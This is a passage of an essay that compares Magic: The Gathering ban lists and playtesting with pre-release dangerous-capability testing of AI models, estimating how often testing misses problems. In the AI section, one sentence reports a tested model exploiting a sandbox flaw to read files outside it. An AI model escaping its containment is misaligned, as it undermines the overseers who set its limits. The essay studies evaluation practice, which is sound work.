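# What card-game ban lists show about predicting exploitable AI capabilities before release

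## How card games and AI models are tested before release

In a collectible card game, players build their own decks from a large and growing pool of cards. The oldest is Magic: The Gathering, which the American company Wizards of the Coast has published since 1993. A Magic deck usually has sixty cards, chosen from many thousands, with at most four copies of most cards. A card that looks weak alone can win a game immediately when combined with the right card, and new sets keep adding possible combinations. Wizards planned seven updates to its ban lists for 2026, one for each major set of new cards, according to CoolStuffInc's *Bans & Unbans Set Several Magic Formats Ablaze* (2026).

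A format is the set of rules for which cards are legal in a kind of tournament. Standard allows sets from roughly the last three years, Modern allows sets from 2003 onward, and Legacy and Vintage allow nearly every card. A format's metagame is the mix of decks that players bring to it at a given time and how those decks fare against one another. If one deck dominates, Wizards can ban a card from the format or, in a few formats, restrict it to one copy per deck. In digital formats, the company can also change a card that players already own. Players call a change that weakens a card a nerf.

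Wizards tests its cards before it prints them, and players still find decks that the testers did not foresee. Similarly, AI developers try to find out before release whether a model can do something dangerous, and after release far more people try things the testers never tried. The card-game record is public and covers more than thirty years. How often and how quickly do players find what the testers missed, and how much of the answer applies to AI?

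### Testing at Wizards of the Coast

A Magic set takes about two and a half years to design and another six months to produce and ship, according to a 2026 Wizards of the Coast account of its playtesting. For most of that time, nobody is looking for the strongest deck. A first team spends two or three months sorting ideas for new mechanics into good, bad and in need of work. A second team, of four to six people, spends four months on the outline of the set. It keeps the cards at about the same strength because testers would leave weak cards unplayed and learn nothing about them. A third team then makes most of the final cards, plays them roughly every week and starts to consider balance.

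Testers search for overpowered decks mainly in the fourth stage, in a group called the Future Future League. Its members build Standard decks from cards that the public will not see for about a year, play them against one another in their own tournaments, and meet to discuss the results. An earlier group, the Future League, worked six months ahead, but Wizards found that this left too little time to act on what the testers learned, so it moved testing six months earlier. The designers do not change the card file while the league plays. Afterwards they adjust cards, and some of the changes get another round of play.

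Since 2017 the people in the league have belonged to a team called Play Design. Wizards of the Coast created it because "problem cards were getting through that we should have caught", according to the company's *Vision Design, Set Design, and Play Design*. *Play Design*, an entry in the fan encyclopedia MTG Wiki, links the decision to a specific two-card combination that the company had missed. Wizards staffed the team from its own research department and the Pro Tour, the game's professional circuit. The wiki lists thirteen current members who work on competitive play and six more on a casual team, which the company added in late 2021.

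The competitive team originally spent three months on each set. The set's designers were still working on it during the first two months, and the competitive team could still make small changes to numbers in the third if necessary. This schedule was based on four Standard sets a year.

Two features of this arrangement limit what testers can find. Melissa DeTora, a professional player who joined the team, told the retailer Card Kingdom that games inside the company are quick, and that people take back plays and stop to discuss whether a card is fun. Those habits are sensible for designers, but tournament players spend all of that time trying to win. The other limit is the lead time. According to MTG Wiki, when cards stayed in Standard for only two years, the testers never saw what people were really playing in time to change the cards that would be played alongside it. At best they could add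 an answer in the seventh or eighth set after the first. So they had to test new cards against a metagame they had partly guessed.

Testing also covers formats unevenly. The league plays Standard, and the competitive team only monitors the older formats, where a new card can be combined with decades of earlier cards. Wizards of the Coast's official page, *Banned and Restricted Lists*, mentions hundreds of hours of playtesting per release and calls it nearly impossible to predict every interaction between new cards and old ones.

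### Who bans a card, and on what grounds

Wizards controls the ban lists of its official formats, and Play Design has influenced them since 2017, according to MTG Wiki's *Banned and restricted cards*. Play Design members also write much of the published reasoning for bans. The people who explain a ban are therefore often the people who let the card through, or their colleagues, so their explanations are well informed but hardly independent.

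The official page puts variety first, so a card becomes a candidate for a ban when every serious player must either play it or build a deck to beat it. The other general ground is power, which the designers judge by win rate (the share of matches a deck wins) and play rate (the share of players who use it). In the August 10 announcement, Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) described a Standard deck that won over 57% of its matches on MTG Arena, the game's online version, and was also the second most played. This worried them because a popular deck normally starts to lose as opponents prepare for it.

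Some bans have little to do with a card's strength. Star City Games' *Weekly MTG Stream Reveals Seven Tentative Banned And Restricted Dates In 2026* reported that one card was banned in November 2025 partly because it was unfun to play against. In June 2026 Wizards banned six cards in Brawl, an online format, including cards that can give one player repeated extra turns while the opponent waits. Other bans are precautions. The designers banned three cards from Standard in August 2026, but only one came from the deck with the alarming numbers. The other two came from its closest rivals, to keep either deck from becoming the next problem.

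A ban also applies to only one format at a time. The main card banned in Standard that August stayed legal in Pioneer, which has a larger card pool, until Wizards of the Coast's *Banned and Restricted Announcement* (2026) removed it there too on November 30. A ban list is therefore a poor count of testing errors until someone sorts the entries by reason.

### Testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities

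A dangerous-capability evaluation, usually run before release, tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm. Developers publish the results in a document called a system card. A recent example is Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one large language model.

Anthropic sorts its most serious tests by threat. For chemical and biological weapons, it uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity now holds back the development of new weapons. Anthropic gathers evidence from evaluations run by people and from automated tasks, including one on designing RNA sequences. For cyberattacks, it scores the model on tests such as ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz. Other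 tests measure how much the model could speed up AI research.

Every such result depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or extra training to get a model to show the most it can do. A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. A model trained to decline harmful requests may decline the test, so developers keep a "helpful-only" version, without safeguards, for some of this work. High scores can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic ran the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 through a simulated covert influence campaign, and the model scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

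Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations. The company also hired or invited outsiders, including METR, an organisation of AI safety researchers, and gave external testers versions with and without harmlessness training. An Anthropic executive told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that preparations for the earlier Claude Fable 5 included red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures. Some testing companies publish independently. Gray Swan offers reports on 78 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

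The British government's AI Security Institute also tests models, and in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable ones. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not releasing the framework publicly.

The length of testing is harder to establish for AI models than for Magic, but dates give an upper limit for Fable 5.1. Anthropic puts the model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data end, in June 2026, and the system card is dated September 1. The finished model cannot have existed before June, so its last training and every test of the final version took about three months at most, though testers can begin earlier on snapshots, which are copies saved during training. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor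 ten weeks later. Outside testers may get much less time. According to *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on the system card of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR and the research group Epoch AI tested that model before release under severe time limits.

Anthropic then uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for that model. Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because the jump in capabilities was too large, and gave it only to a limited group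 of partners for defensive security work.

### A capability and a safeguard

A capability is something a model can do, and a safeguard is a measure that stops it from giving harmful help it is able to give. The difference is unusually easy to see in the models Fable and Mythos because they have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

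The basic design of the safeguards can be simple. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it passed certain risky requests to an older, less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that this would sometimes catch harmless requests, and put the share of sessions affected at under 5%.

A model's capabilities and its safeguards need separate tests. Gray Swan measures the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt, and found 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Neither figure measures how much chemistry the models know. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters for capabilities, which the company grades as High or Critical, and for safeguards. An outsider who finds a way around a safeguard has found a fault in the protection, but the developer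 may already have known about the capability behind it.

### Misses and false alarms

From here on, a "miss" means a strategy or capability that was present at release, was strong enough to force a correction, and went unrecognised in internal testing. This excludes cards that the designers knew were strong but printed anyway, which are a different kind of misjudgement, and cards that became dangerous only when a later set added something to combine them with.

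The Fantasticar, a Magic card from the summer of 2026, meets all three. Within weeks it appeared in more than a dozen kinds of Legacy deck, and in August Wizards banned it in Legacy and restricted it in Vintage. In Klomparens and Klomparens' announcement, one of the designers admitted that the card "didn't get flagged for special attention" in the company's review for those formats.

An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it in the system card. This does not count as a miss, because Anthropic's own testing programme found the problem in time for the release documents.

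A false alarm is the opposite error, in which a card or capability is restricted as dangerous but later proves harmless. Bonder's Ornament was banned in Pauper, a format built from common cards, until Wizards unbanned it on a trial basis. By August 2026 it had become an ordinary card that saw play in a couple of decks, so the company kept it legal. This is decent evidence of a false alarm, though not proof, since the cards around it had changed and the original ban may have been right at the time. Such cases date back to the first list, of January 1994, which included Dingus Egg and Icy Manipulator, according to MTG Wiki's *Banned and restricted cards/Timeline*. Neither card is on the official Vintage list now.

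AI developers use a similar term, "false positive", for a single harmless request that a safeguard blocks. A false alarm, as used here, concerns a whole capability and is much harder to spot. A blocked user can complain the same day, but general users never had Mythos Preview, so their use could not show whether Anthropic needed to hold it back.

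## What ban lists record, and the miss rates they allow

Standard is the best format for measuring what testing misses, because Wizards tests it more than any other and most new sets enter it. From January 1998 through November 2026, Wizards banned 64 cards from Standard. This count comes from MTG Wiki's timeline of every ban, restriction and unban up to December 2025, and from the company's announcements for 2026.

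### Standard bans since 1998

The total starts in 1998 because the 1997 ban list was mostly old restrictions. In January 1997, according to MTG Wiki, Wizards moved every restricted card in Standard to the ban list. Several other cards on the 1997 list were there because they made players gamble with cards they owned. The total counts each card once, in the year Wizards announced the ban, even if the company later lifted it. It includes every ban, whatever the reason, except those that applied only on MTG Arena.

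| Year | Cards banned from Standard | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 | Tolarian Academy, Windfall |
| 1999 | 8 | Memory Jar, Time Spiral |
| 2004 | 1 | Skullclamp |
| 2005 | 8 | Arcbound Ravager, Disciple of the Vault |
| 2011 | 2 | Jace, the Mind Sculptor; Stoneforge Mystic |
| 2017 | 5 | Smuggler's Copter, Felidar Guardian |
| 2018 | 4 | Attune with Aether, Rampaging Ferocidon |
| 2019 | 4 | Oko, Thief of Crowns; Field of the Dead |
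| 2020 | 10 | Omnath, Locus of Creation; Uro, Titan of Nature's Wrath |
| 2022 | 4 | Alrund's Epiphany, The Meathook Massacre |
| 2023 | 3 | Fable of the Mirror-Breaker, Invoke Despair |
| 2025 | 10 | Cori-Steel Cutter, Vivi Ornitier |
| 2026 | 3 | Badgermole Cub, Gran-Gran |
| All other years | 0 | |

In October 2020, Frank Karsten, a member of Magic's Hall of Fame, calculated that 56% of all Standard bans in the previous 15 years had come in the last 12 months, according to Epicstream's *MTG Hall of Famer Reveals Percentage of Banned Cards*. The table gives the same percentage, with 14 of the 25 bans in those 15 years coming in the last 12 months.

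The bans come in bursts. Sixteen of the 29 years had none, and MTG Wiki's *Standard/Trivia* lists two stretches of more than five years, from 2005 to 2011 and from 2011 to 2017, when no card in Standard was under a ban. Since January 2017, Wizards of the Coast has banned 43 cards, two thirds of the total. It made seven scheduled announcements in 2026, the last on November 30, but only the one in August affected Standard.

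### Bans per card and bans per set

The number of bans means little without the number of cards that could have been banned. Nobody seems to publish a count of new cards that entered Standard, but set lists allow a decent estimate. The oldest banned cards in the table come from Tempest, released in October 1997. MTG Wiki's *List of Magic sets* has 104 numbered expansions from Tempest to Star Trek, released in November 2026. Eleven core sets, the basic sets of the game, and two very small extra sets also brought new cards into Standard, for a total of 117 sets. This total excludes five earlier core sets in the period, which contained only reprints.

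According to MTG Wiki's *Set*, the small expansions of the late 1990s had 143 cards, and the usual set between 2020 and 2023 had 261. If the average set added 200 new cards, about 23,400 cards entered Standard, and Wizards banned 0.27% of them, or roughly one in 370.

The rate stays well under 1% even under extreme assumptions about the number of cards. Assuming 143 cards for each expansion and none from the other sets, which is certainly too few, gives a rate of 0.43%. Dorcish Librarian's *How Many Cards (2025?)* (2025) counted 31,658 different cards across all Magic products up to November 2025. Dividing the 61 bans up to that date by this total gives 0.19%, which is too low because many of those cards never entered Standard.

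The rate per set is about a hundred times higher. The 64 banned cards first appeared in 33 sets, so 28% of the 117 sets contained at least one card that Wizards later banned from Standard.

Simple probability explains most of the difference. If each card has a chance p of eventually being banned, and a set has n new cards, the chance that the set contains at least one banned card is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.27% and n at 200, that is 42%. The real share of sets with a banned card is lower because bans cluster. Mirrodin (2003) and Throne of Eldraine (2019) each had six banned cards, and a set with six counts only once.

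The rate per set is the relevant one for a release decision, because Wizards sells whole sets and cannot remove a single card from packs already in shops. One bad card is enough to spoil a format for months, however good the other 199 are. Similarly, an AI developer releases a model with all its abilities at once, so knowing that 99.7% of them were harmless would be little reassurance.

The rate per set has also changed enormously over time:

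| Sets released in | Sets with new cards for Standard | Sets with at least one card banned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997–2005 | 25 | 7 | 28% |
| 2006–2015 | 39 | 1 | 3% |
| 2016–2025 | 46 | 25 | 54% |
| 2026 | 7 | 0 | too early to tell |

The share of sets with a banned card jumped after 2015, which casts doubt on the idea that more testing solves the problem. Wizards created the Play Design team in 2017, but the team finishes a set about eight months before release, so its work is unlikely to have reached players before 2018. Of the 38 sets released from 2018 to 2025, 19 have had a card banned. That share is lower than the six out of eight for 2016 and 2017, but far higher than in the decade before.

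The testers' task also got harder, so they did not necessarily get worse at it. When sets stayed in Standard for two years, the card pool never exceeded 2,261 cards, according to MTG Wiki. It reached 3,340 in 2024, after Wizards had moved to three years. Draftsim reports that 2025 brought more new cards into Standard than any earlier year, and 50% more than 2023. Each card can now be combined with more cards and stays in the format longer, so players have more to find. Wizards also changed how readily it bans cards, which affects all of the ban figures.

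### How long the bans took

The next table gives the number of days from each card's release, or from the day it became legal in tournaments if that was later, to the day its ban took effect. MTG Wiki lists some of these intervals, and the rest are calculated from the dates of sets and announcements.

| Card | Set | Days until the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Omnath, Locus of Creation | Zendikar Rising (2020) | 17 (25 online) |
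| Memory Jar | Urza's Legacy (1999) | 31 |
| Oko, Thief of Crowns | Throne of Eldraine (2019) | 49 |
| Tolarian Academy | Urza's Saga (1998) | 61 |
| Cori-Steel Cutter | Tarkir: Dragonstorm (2025) | 80 |
| Felidar Guardian | Aether Revolt (2017) | about 97 |
| Smuggler's Copter | Kaladesh (2016) | 112 |
| Vivi Ornitier | Final Fantasy (2025) | 150 |
| Badgermole Cub | Avatar: The Last Airbender (2025) | 262 |
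| Jace, the Mind Sculptor | Worldwake (2010) | 511 |
| Monstrous Rage | Wilds of Eldraine (2023) | 661 |
| Stormchaser's Talent | Bloomburrow (2024) | 738 |

(MTG Wiki gives 88 days for Felidar Guardian, but this must be a slip, since the set came out on January 20, 2017 and Wizards did not announce the ban until late April.)

Across all 64 cards, the median time from release to ban was about a year. The famous cases were unusually quick. Wizards banned 13 cards within roughly four months, and at least 30 stayed legal for more than a year. Stormchaser's Talent stayed legal the longest, at just over two years.

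These intervals are a poor guide to how fast players found the problem. A ban comes only after players have found the strategy, enough results have shown that opponents cannot cope with it, and Wizards has made an announcement. The wait for an announcement can take up much of the interval. Wizards made one on March 31, 2025, eleven days before Cori-Steel Cutter came out, and the next one that affected Standard was on June 30. Wizards can act faster. It announced an emergency ban of Memory Jar ten days after the card became legal, though the ban took effect three weeks later. It banned Felidar Guardian two days after announcing that nothing in Standard would change.

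The long intervals have a different weakness, which is that a card that survives for 18 months may have been harmless at first and become dangerous when a later set added a card that combines well with it. Klomparens and Klomparens (2025) describe such a case in the June 2025 announcement. The deck built around Abuelo's Awakening had existed for a while, but it became a leading deck only after Tarkir: Dragonstorm added two new cards to it. Testers who approved Abuelo's Awakening in 2023 could not have played it with cards from 2025. The designers concede that the card had a lower mana cost than they normally allow for its effect, so they had knowingly taken some risk with it.

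### From bans to misses

Not every ban records a miss. In June 2025 Wizards banned seven cards from Standard, but Klomparens and Klomparens wrote that only Cori-Steel Cutter met the criteria for a ban at any time of year. The other six were banned in a yearly "early rotation" window, when Wizards removes cards before their sets would normally leave the format because the cards have made it less fun or narrowed the choice of decks. One of them, Hopeless Nightmare, repeatedly forced opponents to discard cards, and Wizards explicitly banned it to remove tedious play.

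Two of the three bans in August 2026 were also precautions. Excluding those two and the six from the early-rotation window reduces the total from 64 cards in 33 sets to 56 cards in 29 sets. Those 29 are still a quarter of all sets, so the rate per set does not depend much on the most debatable bans. A stricter count would also exclude cards whose strength the designers had recognised before printing them. The timeline does not include reasons, so identifying those cards means checking the designers' own accounts card by card.

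Other corrections never reach the ban list. In 2020 a set called Ikoria introduced companions, cards that a player could keep outside the deck and have available in every game. They were so strong that Wizards changed the rules for all of them after 46 days. No card from Ikoria was ever banned in Standard, so the tables above count the set as clean, although it contained one of the clearest design errors in the game's history. Ban lists also omit nerfs on MTG Arena, which weaken a card without banning it. For example, Dave Finseth writes in the June 2026 announcement by Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) that Wizards had weakened the card Aquatic Subtlety in Alchemy, a digital format, because it was pushing one deck's win rate above the company's target.

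Standard also makes up only part of the record. MTG Rocks counts 30 bans in 2025 across the formats it lists, ten of them in Standard. The others came mostly in formats with larger card pools and less testing, such as Legacy, where a set can cause problems even if it caused none in Standard.

Wizards has changed its ban policy repeatedly, so it is risky to compare one decade with another. In 2017 it began making two announcements for each new set, then switched to a looser schedule within months. From 2020 it could announce a ban on any Monday. In 2023 it moved to one regular update a year, plus rare extra windows three weeks after a set's release. It banned no Standard cards in 2024, then banned seven on one day in June 2025, five of which were already more than a year old. The difference between those two years is therefore partly due to the schedule.

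By February 2026 Wizards had concluded that it had too few chances to act, and Klomparens and Klomparens (2026) gave this as the reason for moving to seven dates a year. They stressed that each date allowed changes but did not guarantee them. So far, the additional dates have not led to more bans in Standard.

The low rate from 2006 to 2015 may reflect unusually good testing, or Wizards may have tolerated strong decks that it would ban today. The ban list alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

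Konami, which publishes Yu-Gi-Oh!, normally allows three copies of a card, but only two if the card is semi-limited, one if it is limited and none if it is forbidden. Konami can therefore weaken a strategy by degrees, and a count of forbidden cards alone would leave out many of its corrections. As in Legacy, old cards do not rotate out of the main tournament format, so any of them can become a problem when a new card arrives.

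Some of the best-known bans in competitive Pokémon come from Smogon, an independent community of players that writes its own rules for online battles. When a Pokémon seems too strong, Smogon may hold a "suspect test", in which players must reach a set standard in ranked battles to vote on a ban. These voters have no product to defend, which is an advantage over Magic's ban list. But Smogon's main formats are single battles, while the official championships use double battles, so a Smogon ban is weak evidence that the game makers' own testing failed.

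### The cards that testing caught

Ban lists leave out the number of dangerous cards that testers catch before release, which is the most important number for judging the testers. If testers catch C dangerous cards and miss M, their catch rate is C / (C + M). The ban list gives an estimate of M, but C stays unknown because the company changes or drops a caught card before anyone outside sees it.

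If Wizards' testers caught 64 dangerous cards while the 64 in the table got through, they found half of them. If they caught 576, they found 90%. The public record would look the same in both cases. It would also look the same if the designers had become more ambitious, so that the testers caught more dangerous cards and let more through.

For this reason, nobody can use the ban list to work out how much good the testing does, but the list can be used to estimate how often a serious problem remains afterward. This happened with about half of the sets released between 2016 and 2025, or 46% without the most debatable bans. A company deciding whether to release needs to know how often problems remain, since the ones its testers have already fixed can no longer hurt anyone. It would need the catch rate to decide whether to hire more testers.

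### Restrictions that proved unnecessary

Ban lists also contain evidence about false alarms, because Wizards often lifts its restrictions. The fairest test is to track a whole group of cards that Wizards restricted together, often on limited evidence. The last column below counts cards that Wizards freed and had not restricted again in the same format by the end of November 2026.

| Group | Cards | Freed and still free |
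|---|---|---|
| First restricted list, January 1994 | 19 | 8 |
| New restrictions in Vintage, September 1999 | 18 | 11 |
| First Modern ban list, August 2011 | 21 | 7 |
| Pre-emptive bans in Historic, April 2021–November 2025 | 59 | 6 |

Wizards had only a few months' experience of its own game when it made the first list, which was a guess. It removed five of the 19 cards from the list within four months, but three of the others, Black Lotus, Ancestral Recall and Time Walk, are still restricted more than thirty years later. Wizards recognised the worst offenders straight away, but also listed cards that only looked dangerous.

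In September 1999, after a year in which fast combination decks had forced ten bans in Standard, Wizards restricted 18 cards at once in Vintage. It has since lifted 11 of those restrictions. Modern's first ban list was precautionary in a different sense, because Wizards drew it up before the format had any official paper tournaments. The list included Jace, the Mind Sculptor, which Wizards had just banned from Standard. Jace has been legal in Modern since 2018. The card most recently unbanned from that list was Umezawa's Jitte, in May 2026, according to Draftsim.

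Historic, a format on MTG Arena with a large pool of older cards, is the purest case. When Wizards adds famous old cards to Arena, it often bans some of them in Historic before anyone can play them there. Klomparens (2025) listed five such "pre-bans" in November 2025. Wizards lifted one of them, on Force of Negation, after 91 days, in February 2026. It lifted four other pre-emptive bans at the same time, and none of the five unbanned cards had been banned again by the end of November 2026. Wizards had already unbanned another pre-banned card, Counterspell, in 2025.

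Six out of 59 is a minimum for the number of false alarms. The other 53 cards may all be too strong for Historic, or many may be harmless, but nobody has played them there in ranked games, so there are no results to check. The six may not all have been errors either, because Wizards unbanned five of them in an overhaul that also banned four other cards, and those five might have caused trouble before the overhaul.

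False alarms usually take much longer to correct than misses. In the group from 1999, the 11 cards that were later unbanned waited a median of nine years. For the seven from Modern's first list, the median was between four and five years. The median Standard ban came after one year. When a card is too strong, people win tournaments with it every weekend, and those wins are evidence for banning it. Tournament results can't show whether a banned card is now safe, because nobody can play it, so someone at Wizards has to decide that unbanning it to find out is worth the risk.

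Unbanning a card sometimes turns out to be a mistake. Wizards unbanned Golgari Grave-Troll in Modern in 2015 and had to ban it again two years later. The extreme case is Candelabra of Tawnos, which Wizards unbanned in Legacy in 1999 and banned again in June 2026. For most of those 27 years, the original ban would have counted as a false alarm. Then players found a new use for the card in a deck built largely from much newer cards. The danger often lies in a combination of cards, and Wizards can change which of them it bans. On November 30, 2026, it unbanned Amalia Benavides Aguirre in Pioneer and banned Wildgrowth Walker, the other half of the combination that had got Amalia banned.

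Wizards has to choose which kind of error it prefers, and its choice differs by format. In Historic it bans first, but in Legacy and Vintage it is reluctant to ban a card before people have played it, partly because players come to those formats for powerful cards. Players noticed The Fantasticar in previews before its June 2026 release, and the designers agreed that it looked risky, especially in Vintage. They decided to wait, and Klomparens and Klomparens announced a ban and restriction in August, 45 days after release.

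## Designers' explanations of the cards they misjudged

Only the designers know whether they released a banned card because testers overlooked the danger or because they accepted the risk. For a few notorious cards, they have publicly explained what they tested, what they changed afterwards and what they missed.

The designers' explanations assume some knowledge of the game. Players spend mana to play most cards. Mana comes mainly from land cards, and a player may normally play only one land a turn. A creature's power is the damage it deals, and its toughness is the damage needed to kill it. The rules limit how many cards and how much mana players get, so a card that gives extra cards or mana for little in return is the classic warning sign.

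### Nadu, Winged Wisdom

Wizards of the Coast released Nadu in June 2024 in Modern Horizons 3, a set it made for Modern and never put into Standard. Wizards banned the card in Modern on August 26. With the ban, it published an explanation by Michael Majors, the set's lead designer, who called Nadu a design mistake and took responsibility for it.

For almost all of the set's development, Nadu differed from the released card, though it was already a three-mana flying creature with 3 power and 4 toughness. It let its owner play creatures and other lasting cards even during the opponent's turn. Whenever an opponent aimed a spell or ability at one of the owner's cards in play, the owner revealed the top card of their deck, put it into play if it was a land, and otherwise added it to their hand. Opponents decided how often this happened and could often avoid it. The testers played this version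 in several decks and considered it a useful supporting card.

Their testing differed from the year-ahead league for Standard. Wizards brought in a small group of contractors who worked only on this set, alongside a few of the company's play designers. They played more intensively than the league does, but for fewer weeks. People from several departments then did a series of final checks on the set, as they do before every release. In one of these meetings, people worried about what flash would do in Commander, a casual format usually played by four people. The designers removed the ability, but the card no longer had an obvious audience, so Majors rewrote it as something Commander players could build a deck around.

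The new text gave the reward to each of the owner's creatures, up to twice a turn, and no longer required an opponent to do the aiming. Owners could now collect it by aiming things at their own creatures, and a few old Magic cards let them do this quickly without spending mana. One is Shuko, a piece of equipment that a player can attach to a creature as often as they like. Each attachment counts as aiming an ability at the creature, so every creature can give its owner two cards a turn. Any lands among those cards go straight into play. Springheart Nantuko, from the same set as the redesigned card, can turn each arriving land into a new creature, which can give two more cards. A player can continue like this until they have drawn their entire deck.

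Majors wrote that he and the last colleagues who saw the card had missed its interaction with free abilities. "We didn't playtest with Nadu's final iteration," he wrote, explaining that the set was too far along.

Players found the combination during previews by reading the card, before anyone could own it. That is hard to reconcile with the guide to playtesting in which Wizards of the Coast maintains that "nothing can replace actually playing with the cards". A designer who had searched a card database for free abilities that target a creature would have found a short list that included Shuko.

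But people who knew the combination still did not know how good the deck would be. The first versions were fragile or treated Nadu as an extra, and before the Pro Tour the card looked strong but not clearly worth a ban. The professionals then rebuilt the deck. They replaced Thassa's Oracle, a card that wins the game for a player who has drawn every card but does little before that. The replacement was a convoluted loop that gave them practically unlimited mana and a way past almost anything an opponent could do. Nadu decks won 59% of their matches at the tournament and took the title. According to Cards Realm's *Mark Rosewater shares his thoughts on the Nadu controversy*, five of the top eight players used Nadu, and the winning combination could take ten minutes or more to finish. Nadu's results fell afterwards, partly because the clock in online games makes the loop impractical. Majors thought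 the long turns justified a ban even at a lower win rate.

The Shuko combination alone was enough reason for Wizards to stop Nadu, even without foreseeing the finished deck. Some players had guessed that the company was trying to print the strongest card it could get away with, and asked why Nadu had 4 toughness. Majors answered that if he had understood the risk, he would have replaced the whole text instead of lowering a number. He did not know about Shuko, but he wrote, "I was aware that I didn't fully understand the implications" of the new text. He now thinks that a designer with this kind of doubt should ask more people and, if they have no clear answer either, return to a design that everyone understands.

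### Skullclamp

Wizards had made much the same mistake twenty years earlier. Skullclamp, from the February 2004 set Darksteel, is also a piece of equipment. It takes one mana to play and one to attach, and it adds 1 to a creature's power and subtracts 1 from its toughness. When that creature dies, its owner draws two cards.

The penalty kills a creature with only 1 toughness as soon as the clamp is attached. The player spends one mana and loses a small creature but draws two cards, and in the right deck some of those are more small creatures.

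Card Kingdom's *On This Date in Magic History* summarises an article that Aaron Forsythe, one of the designers, wrote a few days after the ban to explain the error. The first version of Skullclamp took three mana to play and two to attach, and it did not change the creature's power or toughness. Nobody considered it dangerous. Late in development, Wizards decided to make the set's equipment stronger and gave the card its final text. The testers still had a month left, but none of them thought to try the new version, which Forsythe admitted was a major oversight.

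The designers may have misjudged Skullclamp partly because its last change looked like a weakening. After the ban, a contributor to Star City Games described the change as a piece of junk going from +1/+2 to +1/−1, and doubted that it deserved a memo. (Forsythe had written that the designers often sent one round when a change would affect their testing of tournament decks.) No other equipment lowered a creature's toughness, and a player could not put the clamp on an opponent's creature, so the penalty looked like a fair exchange for the two cards the player drew when the creature died. The penalty actually made the card so strong, because it let players kill their own creatures for little mana. The same contributor thought that a clamp with +1/+0 would probably have stayed legal.

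Mark Gottlieb's official preview of Skullclamp described the card's main use before the set went on sale. He suggested putting it on Birds of Paradise, a creature with 1 toughness, to draw through the deck, though he may not have realised how far players could take this. An early review, Library of Leng's *Pizzeria Uno*, describes a game in which the reviewer drew sixteen extra cards by the sixth turn. One player, Justin, had assumed that Wizards was deliberately testing where the limit was. In *Banning Skullclamp part two*, he was "literally, stunned" to learn that nobody at the company had seen a problem.

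Chris Romeo argued in Star City Games' *From Right Field* that Skullclamp only helped decks that were already too good, and that Wizards should have banned Arcbound Ravager, Disciple of the Vault and Goblin Warchief instead. Wizards soon extended the Skullclamp ban to several other formats, which suggests the card was a problem in itself. But Romeo was at least partly right, since Wizards banned Arcbound Ravager and Disciple of the Vault in 2005. An explanation that follows one card through development can easily leave out the other cards that made it so dangerous.

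### Oko, Thief of Crowns

Oko is a planeswalker card from the 2019 set Throne of Eldraine. A planeswalker stays in play, and its owner can use one of its abilities each turn without using more mana. Some abilities add loyalty counters to the card and others use them up. Opponents can also remove these counters by attacking the planeswalker.

The ability that caused the trouble turned any creature or artifact into an Elk, a 3/3 creature with no abilities. Oko's owner could use it to turn a worthless object of their own into a decent fighter, or to make the opponent's best creature ordinary. Each use also added a counter to Oko, making it harder to remove. Players needed three mana to play Oko, so they often had it in play before their opponents could do much about it.

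When Wizards banned Oko in Standard that November, Bryan Hawley, who led Play Design, published an explanation titled *Play Design Lessons Learned*. He said there was no simple explanation for the mistake. Earlier versions of the card had most of their strength in a broader ability to steal an opponent's cards, which was even less fun to face than the Elks. The team was also rebuilding the deck Oko was meant for, changing the costs of other planeswalkers and trying one design after another to find something enjoyable. After what Hawley called "a slew of late redesigns", the team had lost sight of how strong the card was.

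Oko's designers knew about the dangerous ability but misjudged it. Hawley did not write that the card's last version had gone untested, as the last versions of Nadu and Skullclamp had. Melissa DeTora had given a similar explanation on a livestream a month earlier, before the ban. According to Epicstream, she said Play Design had wanted Oko to be strong but had underestimated the Elk ability as a defence against creatures and artifacts.

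Oko also followed a deliberate increase in the strength of Wizards' sets. Wizards had made its main sets weaker for several years, and Hawley's team concluded that this had made Standard more fragile, because a single card above the general level could dominate. From late 2018 the team raised the strength of each set and returned to types of card it knew were risky, including low-mana planeswalkers. Hawley defended the general strength of Throne of Eldraine and described Oko as an outlier. He conceded that three-mana planeswalkers were riskier than the team had thought, though it had already considered them a serious risk.

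### Felidar Guardian

Felidar Guardian, from the January 2017 set Aether Revolt, is the clearest case of a combination that Wizards failed to see, although the explanation for it is the least detailed. When this creature enters play, its owner can remove another of their own cards from play and return it at once, as if it were new. Saheeli Rai, a planeswalker from the preceding set, can copy a creature, and the copy can attack immediately.

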